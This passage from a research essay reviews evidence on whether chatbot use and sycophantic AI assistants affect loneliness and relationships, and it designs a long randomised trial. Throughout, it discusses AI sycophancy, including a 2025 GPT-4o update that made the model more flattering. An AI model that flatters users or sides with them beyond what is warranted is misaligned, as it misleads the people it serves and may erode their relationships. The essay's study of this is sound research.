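The evidence for reverse causation is more consistent than the evidence for harm because it appeared with both measures. Elizabeth Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so it should change less. That is plausible, but measurement error could also explain the difference. The survey measured emotional isolation with a single question, so those scores were probably less reliable. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* uses loneliness and social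 anxiety to show how unreliable measures can make one variable seem to predict later changes in another.

Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. They also asked about major events such as breakups and relocations. This deals with some of the causes that change over time, but it would miss others, such as a friend having a baby.

An experiment from Dunn's group provides a partial check. Students randomly assigned to talk to another student became less lonely than those assigned to a supportive chatbot, who did no better than students who wrote in a journal. This suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for company, but not that it makes people lonelier.

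*Living with AI Companions* covers a similar period but supports weaker conclusions. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no clear direct link to later well-being (β = −0.03, *p* = 0.51). Links were clearer between answers within the follow-up survey, where heavier users spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17) and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

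The researchers read this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured time with people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Heavy users were also less likely than light users to return for the follow-up. They adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover the answers the missing 63% would have given.

A single study can even find links to both more and less loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed students through three surveys. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about social situations, and anxious students were later lonelier. Yet feeling supported was directly linked to slightly less loneliness. The analysis used a cross-lagged panel model without random intercepts, so stable differences between students could have contributed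 to either result.

These surveys measured chatbot use, but not how often the chatbot agreed with users, how well users tolerated disagreement, or how skilled they were at handling conflict. A link between chatbot use and loneliness would matter, but it would be weak evidence on whether chatbots' agreement changes what people expect of each other.

### From minutes of use to what the AI said

Most of these studies rely on people's own estimates of their use, which are often wrong. Random errors in these estimates usually make a link look weaker than it is. If reported minutes correlate at 0.5 with actual minutes, a true correlation of 0.10 between use and an accurately measured outcome will look like 0.05.

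Other inaccurate answers create false correlations. Przybylski and Weinstein warn of mischievous responding, in which teenagers give extreme answers for fun. Suppose one in a hundred teenagers claims both to play violent games constantly and to fight constantly, and so scores three standard deviations above average on each. Even if play and fighting are otherwise unrelated, the correlation will be about 0.08. A survey of AI users could produce a false correlation in the same way, or because gloomy people exaggerate both their reliance on a chatbot and their trouble with friends.

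Even a perfect measure of the time people spend with a chatbot can miss large differences in how they use it. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, separates conversation and advice from uses such as programming and translation. But of two people who both seek advice, one may complain to a chatbot instead of calling her brother, while the other rehearses the call. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment from Dunn's group, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go on to have it. The chatbot's supportive manner didn't affect how they rated the real conversation.

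Researchers could use chat logs to distinguish these uses. Participants can download and donate their conversations, and researchers can count how often the AI sided with the user in a dispute. Fang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 messages in four weeks, so large-scale log analysis is feasible.

Researchers would also need to know how often people would have sided with the user, because someone who behaves well deserves more agreement. They could show a sample of the same messages to human readers and calculate

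extra agreement = disputes discussed × (share the AI endorsed − share people would endorse).

The table shows two invented users with the same daily use.

| | Minutes a day | Disputes discussed each month | AI sided with her | People would have sided with her | Extra agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 disputes |
| Jo | 30 | 20 | 90% | 40% | 10 disputes |

Ruth and Jo would look identical in a survey that recorded only minutes of use, but if sycophancy matters, only Jo's expectations should change. With logs from several months, researchers could also check whether Jo's ratings of her friends fell after months when the assistant gave her more extra agreement than usual.

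Donated logs may be incomplete, because people may delete embarrassing conversations or use a second assistant that the researchers don't know about. Logs also contain details about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part, so researchers would have to remove names and perhaps score the conversations on the participant's device. People willing to donate their logs may also differ from everyone else, as the small share of players who joined the study of shooting games suggests.

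Logs also don't rule out reverse causation. If Jo can't bear to be contradicted, she may describe her quarrels one-sidedly or keep rephrasing her question until the AI agrees. Her intolerance would then have caused the sycophancy in her logs. To find out whether sycophancy also causes intolerance, researchers need the AI's level of agreement to vary in ways that users didn't cause.

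## What would a long randomised study need?

Random assignment creates that kind of variation, but experimenters have rarely kept it up for long. The 2013 experiment on violent games by Hasan and colleagues, which Hilgard later questioned, had "long-term" in its title but lasted three days. Participants also played each day shortly before the researchers measured their aggression, as the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out on his blog, so the experiment measured an immediate effect three times. The paper didn't report the time between playing and measurement, which Gelman guessed was about five minutes.

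In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) ran a much longer trial. They randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely played games to *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful life simulation *The Sims 3*, or no game. The players averaged more than 30 hours over two months. The researchers tested participants at least a day after the last session, and again two months later.

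The researchers measured 52 outcomes and compared the violent game with each alternative at both times, for a total of 208 tests. About ten of those should be significant by chance alone. Eight were significant, only three of them in the direction of harm, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

This is good evidence against a large lasting effect but weak evidence against a small one. Kühn and colleagues calculated that each test could detect a correlation of 0.16, or a *d* of about 0.32. That looks too optimistic. With 25 and 24 people left in the two gaming groups, the power formula applied earlier to the Replika trial gives a smallest detectable *d* of 0.80, or about 0.6 after adjusting for people's first scores. By the second follow-up, most of the analyses included only about 39 of the 60 people assigned to a game.

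### A repeated effect or a lasting one?

Suppose a woman talks to a sycophantic AI most days for a year, and her satisfaction with her friends is 0.20 standard deviations lower than it would otherwise have been. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each conversation may leave her briefly impatient with people. She may have come to expect more of her friends, in a way that fades once the conversations stop. Or she may have changed permanently.

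| | Minutes after a conversation | The next day | Two weeks after the last conversation | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impatience | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expectations that fade | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lasting change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A test minutes after a conversation can't tell these apart, and waiting a day rules out only the first. To separate the other two, researchers need to measure again during a washout, a period after the treatment ends. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure anything after people stopped using the AI, so the drop in satisfaction they found could belong in any row.

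An effect that fades when people stop using the assistant can still matter, because most users don't stop. But it would be easier to fix than a lasting one, since making the assistant less agreeable would undo the damage within weeks.

The closest thing to a washout in research on AI assistants comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. People in the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations, *p* = 0.03) and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

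That looks like a lasting change, but the two-week group also said they were still using AI less, so the break may not have ended for some of them. Their usage records, which only some participants shared, showed no significant difference. The trial also can't show whether agreement matters. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had replaced small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

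Kirk and colleagues had a separate group talk to the AI once and return about a month later. By then, the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship. Warmth did have an effect after four weeks of daily use, but the researchers measured that effect in the final session, so it may not have lasted either.

A washout is hard to arrange when participants can go straight back to their own assistants. One solution is to give everyone the same neutral AI for three months after the main treatment ends. Any remaining difference between the groups would then come from the earlier treatment. The neutral AI might speed up recovery, so the trial could underestimate how long an effect would last in people who stopped using AI altogether.

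### How long, and how much agreement?

The earlier calculation started from an effect of 0.20 after three weeks. If half of the effect fades each week, it reaches only 0.23 after six months, but if a tenth fades, it reaches 0.69. Six months is long enough to distinguish the two cases.

Continuing the study for a year would allow more time for any decline in conflict skills to appear. Someone who has one serious quarrel a month, and takes half of them to an AI instead of to the other person, misses only three chances to practise in six months, which is unlikely to make them noticeably worse at apologising. Even a year may be too short for adults, who have had decades of practice.

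The trial should also include intermediate levels of agreement. Kirk and colleagues compared five versions of their AI and found that attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most intense one. If sycophancy works the same way, an experiment that compares only a neutral AI with an extremely sycophantic one could miss the harm done by the versions in between, which are the ones companies sell.

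Three versions of the assistant would cover the relevant range of agreeableness. One would take no side, one would endorse users' actions as often as the human advisers did in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues (39%), and one would endorse them as often as the AI models did (87%). The second version would show whether an assistant that is only as agreeable as people does any harm. A fourth group would write about their problems without an AI, for the reasons given in the section on comparisons.

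Over a year, many users will tell a flattering assistant to be blunter, or a neutral one to be kinder. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, the style of models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for models whose internal workings the researchers had adjusted. Internal adjustment is therefore the better method for a long trial, although it requires an open model.

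Changing a model's warmth can also unintentionally change how sycophantic it is. As Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. Their four-week trial used a slightly narrower range, but its warmer versions were presumably more sycophantic too. The trial's null result on social health is therefore some evidence about sycophancy as well as warmth.

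Participants may also lose interest. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using the service within about a year. If researchers paid people for each conversation, they would be studying conversations that people have for money. Kühn and colleagues paid for test sessions but not for play, because they feared that payment would spoil the fun. A long trial could likewise offer a good assistant free of charge and pay only for surveys. Its analysis should include people who stop using the assistant, counted in their assigned groups, because those who keep using a flattering AI may differ from those who keep using a neutral one.

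### When the people around the user change too

Felton's distinction between a woman's own use and her friends' use matters most when expectations are shared. How bluntly colleagues can criticise each other's work depends on what everyone in the office is used to. If one of them starts using a sycophantic AI, colleagues who still have the old habits may keep hers in place, but if everyone starts using one, no such colleagues remain.

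*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* presents longitudinal evidence that aggression linked to violent games spreads to other people. Friends tend to be alike to begin with, so such evidence can't easily separate influence from similarity. An experiment can. Researchers could randomly choose classes in which no students, half of them or all of them get the sycophantic AI, while the rest get the neutral one. These invented averages show tolerance of disagreement on a seven-point scale:

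| Share of the class with the sycophantic AI | Students with the neutral AI | Students with the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | – |
| Half | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| All | – | 4.6 |

In mixed classes, an ordinary trial would find that tolerance differs by only 0.1 between students with the sycophantic AI and students with the neutral one. But switching a whole class to the sycophantic AI lowers tolerance by 0.4. Students with the neutral AI also score 0.1 lower in mixed classes than in classes without the sycophantic AI, purely because of their classmates.

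*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) uses simulated students to explore effects on a whole class. A simulation can help researchers decide what to measure, but its results depend on how the designers expect students to behave.

Couples are the easiest group to recruit, and their disagreements matter most to them. If both partners take the same quarrel to a sycophantic AI, each may come back more convinced they are right, an effect that a trial of individuals would miss. Workplaces are convenient because many employers already choose one assistant for all their staff, but employees use that assistant mostly for work and may feel they can't refuse to take part.

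Even a trial that assigns individuals should survey a friend or partner of each participant. These friends and partners can report on the participants, as proposed in the section on measures, and answer the same questions about their own expectations. If those close to people with the sycophantic AI become less tolerant without using it themselves, the effect has spread.

### Other assistants, new models and memory

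Many participants will already use an AI assistant. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 35% of people used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week. Suppose everyone in a new trial has half their personal conversations with an outside assistant that is as agreeable as the trial's sycophantic version. The neutral group then gets half the sycophantic group's dose of agreeableness. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a true effect of 0.10 will appear as 0.05, and detecting it will take four times as many people.

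Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent outside use. Their browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. Even with an $80 bonus for complying, only 81% of those who finished the two-week break complied fully, and the extension couldn't detect the use of another company's app on a phone. Few people would accept such blocking for a year, so researchers should make the assigned assistant good enough to be people's first choice and regularly ask what else they use.

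People who use no AI are also becoming harder to find. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers will increasingly have to study people who give it up, because too few people will be starting to use it. Those who give it up know what they have lost, so a group without AI will increasingly differ from one that never had it.

The models will change during a long trial. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which is far behind current systems. If a trial started today with a fixed model and took two years to publish, its model would also be out of date by then.

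A commercial model can change or be withdrawn during a long study. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, then promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints.

The best compromise is probably to hold the assistant's behaviour constant while letting the model change. Before each update, researchers would run the new model on the same few hundred personal dilemmas and adjust it until it agreed with users as often as the old one did. All groups would switch on the same day. If the effect of agreement stayed about the same across three models, it would be more likely to apply to the next one too. A smaller group could instead keep the original model throughout, to show whether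 the updates themselves made a difference.

Memory complicates this further. Ibrahim and colleagues' AI forgot each conversation, but many commercial assistants now remember their users. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general increase. An assistant that remembers a year of a user's complaints about her brother may take her side more readily in December than in January, so the dose of agreement would rise even if the model stayed the same.

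Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half their participants an AI with memory. Those participants clearly noticed it, but it had little effect on most outcomes, including social health. This suggests memory isn't the most urgent thing to vary, although an assistant could learn much more in a year than it could from summaries of four weeks of short chats. At a minimum, researchers should check every month how often each version agrees with its actual users.

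### How many people?

For 80% power to detect a *d* of 0.10, 1,600 people per group have to finish the trial. If 16% drop out, as in the AI groups of the three-week trial, researchers have to recruit 1,600/0.84, or about 1,900, per group. More will probably drop out over a year. Zhao and colleagues had lost 20% of participants by the end of two weeks, and *Living with AI Companions* lost 63% between its two surveys. If 40% drop out, researchers have to recruit about 2,700 people per group.

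Adjusting for people's pre-trial scores reduces these sample sizes. If the first and last scores correlate at *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². In the trial by Kühn and colleagues, repeated measures correlated at 0.68 on average, which would reduce a required sample of 1,600 to about 860. Over a year the correlation may be lower, and at 0.5 the trial would need 1,200.

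Averaging several follow-ups helps more. With *k* of them, all correlating with each other and with the first score at *r*, the multiplier is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* − *r*².

For four follow-ups and an *r* of 0.68, this is 0.30, or about 480 people per group. That assumes the effect is 0.10 throughout. If it grows evenly from 0.025 at the first follow-up to 0.10 at the last, the average is 0.0625 and the trial needs about 1,220 people per group. Researchers who expect slow growth should therefore rely on the final measurement, when the effect is largest.

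Assigning whole classes or couples increases the numbers, because people in the same group resemble each other and so provide less separate information. For groups of *m* people, the multiplier is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between groups. The values of *ρ* in the table are guesses.

| Design, for a *d* of 0.10 | Finishing, per arm | Recruited if 16% drop out | Recruited if 40% drop out |
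|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, final score only | 1,600 | 1,900 | 2,700 |
| Individuals, adjusted for first score (*r* = 0.68) | 860 | 1,020 | 1,430 |
| Couples (*ρ* = 0.3), final score only | 2,080 | 2,480 | 3,470 |
| Teams of 10 (*ρ* = 0.05), final score only | 2,320 | 2,760 | 3,870 |
| Classes of 25 (*ρ* = 0.05), final score only | 3,520 | 4,190 | 5,870 |

The last row works out to about 140 complete classes for each version of the AI. If a shared change in norms doubles the effect to 0.20, each version needs only 880 people, or 35 classes. So if critics of agreeable AI are right about norms, assigning whole groups can require fewer people than assigning individuals.

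The worst problem with dropout is that different kinds of people may leave each group, and recruiting more people doesn't solve it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a much larger bonus. Suppose the extra people who left the one-day group would have ended up half a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed. Losing them would make that group look about 0.07 standard deviations lonelier, which is most of the 0.10 difference the trial found.

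Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for dropout and got similar results, but this corrects only for differences they had measured. Paying every group the same amount is a better safeguard. People who stop using the AI can also remain in the study, so researchers should keep asking them to answer a two-minute survey.

### Could companies or accidents provide the answer?

A trial with three versions of an AI and a writing group would need about 7,600 people for a year, even with only 16% dropout. An AI company could recruit that many in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If OpenAI randomly split 100,000 of them between two versions and only 5% answered a survey, each version would have 2,500 responses, enough to detect a *d* of 0.08.

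Companies already run short experiments of this kind. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, it tested the update on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, which was part of why OpenAI released it. The company looked at ratings and usage, which don't measure effects on friendships.

A study during the 2020 American election is a precedent for something better. Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months, as UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the academics on the study had the final say over what they published. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

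Such terms prevent censorship, but they don't give outsiders control of the product. One of the experiments used Facebook's ordinary feed as its comparison, and the feed changed partway through. Researchers working with an AI company would need advance notice of every update, a record of which version each person used, and data that an outside team could check. Kirk and colleagues avoided this dependence by running an open model themselves, which meant using a less capable one.

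Researchers without a company's help could use an encouragement design. They would randomly choose some users of ordinary assistants, show them how to make theirs less agreeable, and leave the rest alone. The effect of the change is then

effect on those who switch = difference in outcome between the groups / difference in the share who switch.

If encouragement raises the share of people who switch by 20 percentage points and average satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations, the effect on those who switched because of it is 0.10 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 40,000 people per group. The calculation also assumes that encouragement affects satisfaction only by getting people to change the setting. But telling people that their assistant flatters them may make them discount its praise even if they never change the setting.

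The April 2025 update would be hard to use as a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes people's treatment. Users didn't choose the update, but nearly all of them got it at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. They also had it for less than a week. OpenAI released it over a Thursday and Friday, adjusted the model's instructions late on the Sunday and started to withdraw the update on the Monday. If a week of sycophancy lowers satisfaction by 0.11 and the effect halves each week, less than 0.01 would remain a month later. The public complaints may also have made users distrust praise.

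*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after 30 occasions on which companies changed or withdrew AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after these events. This rise is weak evidence of how the companions had affected people's relationships, because losing one can hurt whether or not it was good for its user. The sample also leans towards harm, because the study included events that left users with some access only if there was a record of users reacting badly.

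The most useful natural experiment would be a staggered release planned by a company. When the company next makes its assistant less agreeable, it could release the change to a random half of consenting users six months before the rest. The users still waiting would be the comparison group, and everyone would eventually get the version the company thinks is better.

### Consent, harm and when to stop

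Giving people a year of flattery to find out whether it damages their friendships may seem wrong. The objection is weaker if no participant gets an assistant more sycophantic than those already on sale, and weaker still if researchers recruit people who already use such assistants and randomly give some of them a less agreeable version. These precautions matter most for adolescents. Researchers shouldn't assign them extra flattery, but they could test a reduction if both the teenagers and their parents consent.

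Adults can consent to the study without learning its hypothesis. Researchers can tell them that their AI assistant may agree with them more or less than other assistants do, that its advice may be poor, and that they will get a full explanation at the end. Friends who answer surveys also need to consent. The people participants complain about usually can't consent, although the assistant's advice may harm them. That is a reason for every version of the assistant to stop agreeing when a user describes abuse or plans to hurt someone. Every version should also stop agreeing when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusions.

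Every conversation in Kirk and colleagues' study had a button that ended it and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical faults. That is reassuring about warm chatbots, but someone whose marriage is slowly getting worse and who thinks the AI is helping won't press it. A long trial should also ask about serious events, such as separations and losing contact with relatives, and have a clinician follow up on worrying answers.

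Ending the trial can do harm too. In the last week of the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants became sadder about losing their AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye to it, even though this took extra time. Do and colleagues found that reactions tended to be worse when companies gave users little help with the change. Researchers should therefore tell participants the end date at the start and remind them before it arrives. They shouldn't treat a survey from the first few days after the trial as the washout result, since it may mostly measure how much people miss the AI.

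An independent board should decide whether to stop the trial early. If it tests the results each time another quarter of the participants finish, and stops at the first *p*-value below .05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 13%. Stricter thresholds for the early tests prevent this. One common scheme requires a *p*-value below about .00005 at the first test and .043 at the last. An excess of suicide attempts or violence in one group is a reason to stop, even before the difference reaches statistical significance. The trial should continue despite a small drop in satisfaction, because its purpose is to measure such drops.

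### Which results would count?

The table shows how researchers could interpret the main results if they chose 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. They should publish a similar table before the trial starts.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Three months after the sycophantic AI is withdrawn, tolerance or conflict skill is worse by clearly more than 0.10, and friends notice it | For a lasting change |
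| The same difference appears during use but has gone three months later | For an effect that lasts only while people use the AI; against a lasting change |
| All differences are clearly smaller than 0.10 throughout, the versions really differed in agreement, and people used little outside AI | Against |
| People with the sycophantic AI handle conflict better | Against, and a reason to look for benefits |
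| People take more problems to the AI but treat and judge others as before | Neither |
| People rate their friends lower, but behaviour and friends' reports don't change | Neither, because they may only be using the scale differently |
| The range of likely effects includes both zero and 0.10 | Neither |
| The groups don't differ, but half of all personal conversations were with other assistants | Neither |
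| The groups differ, but one lost many more people than the other | Neither, until a better trial finds the same |

Three outcomes, two sycophantic versions and five surveys would give 30 comparisons with the neutral AI, and one or two would probably be significant by chance, so the researchers should name one as the main test. A good choice would be tolerance of disagreement in a live conversation with a stranger, three months after the end. It tests for a lasting change in how people treat each other, and it doesn't depend on how they rate their friends.
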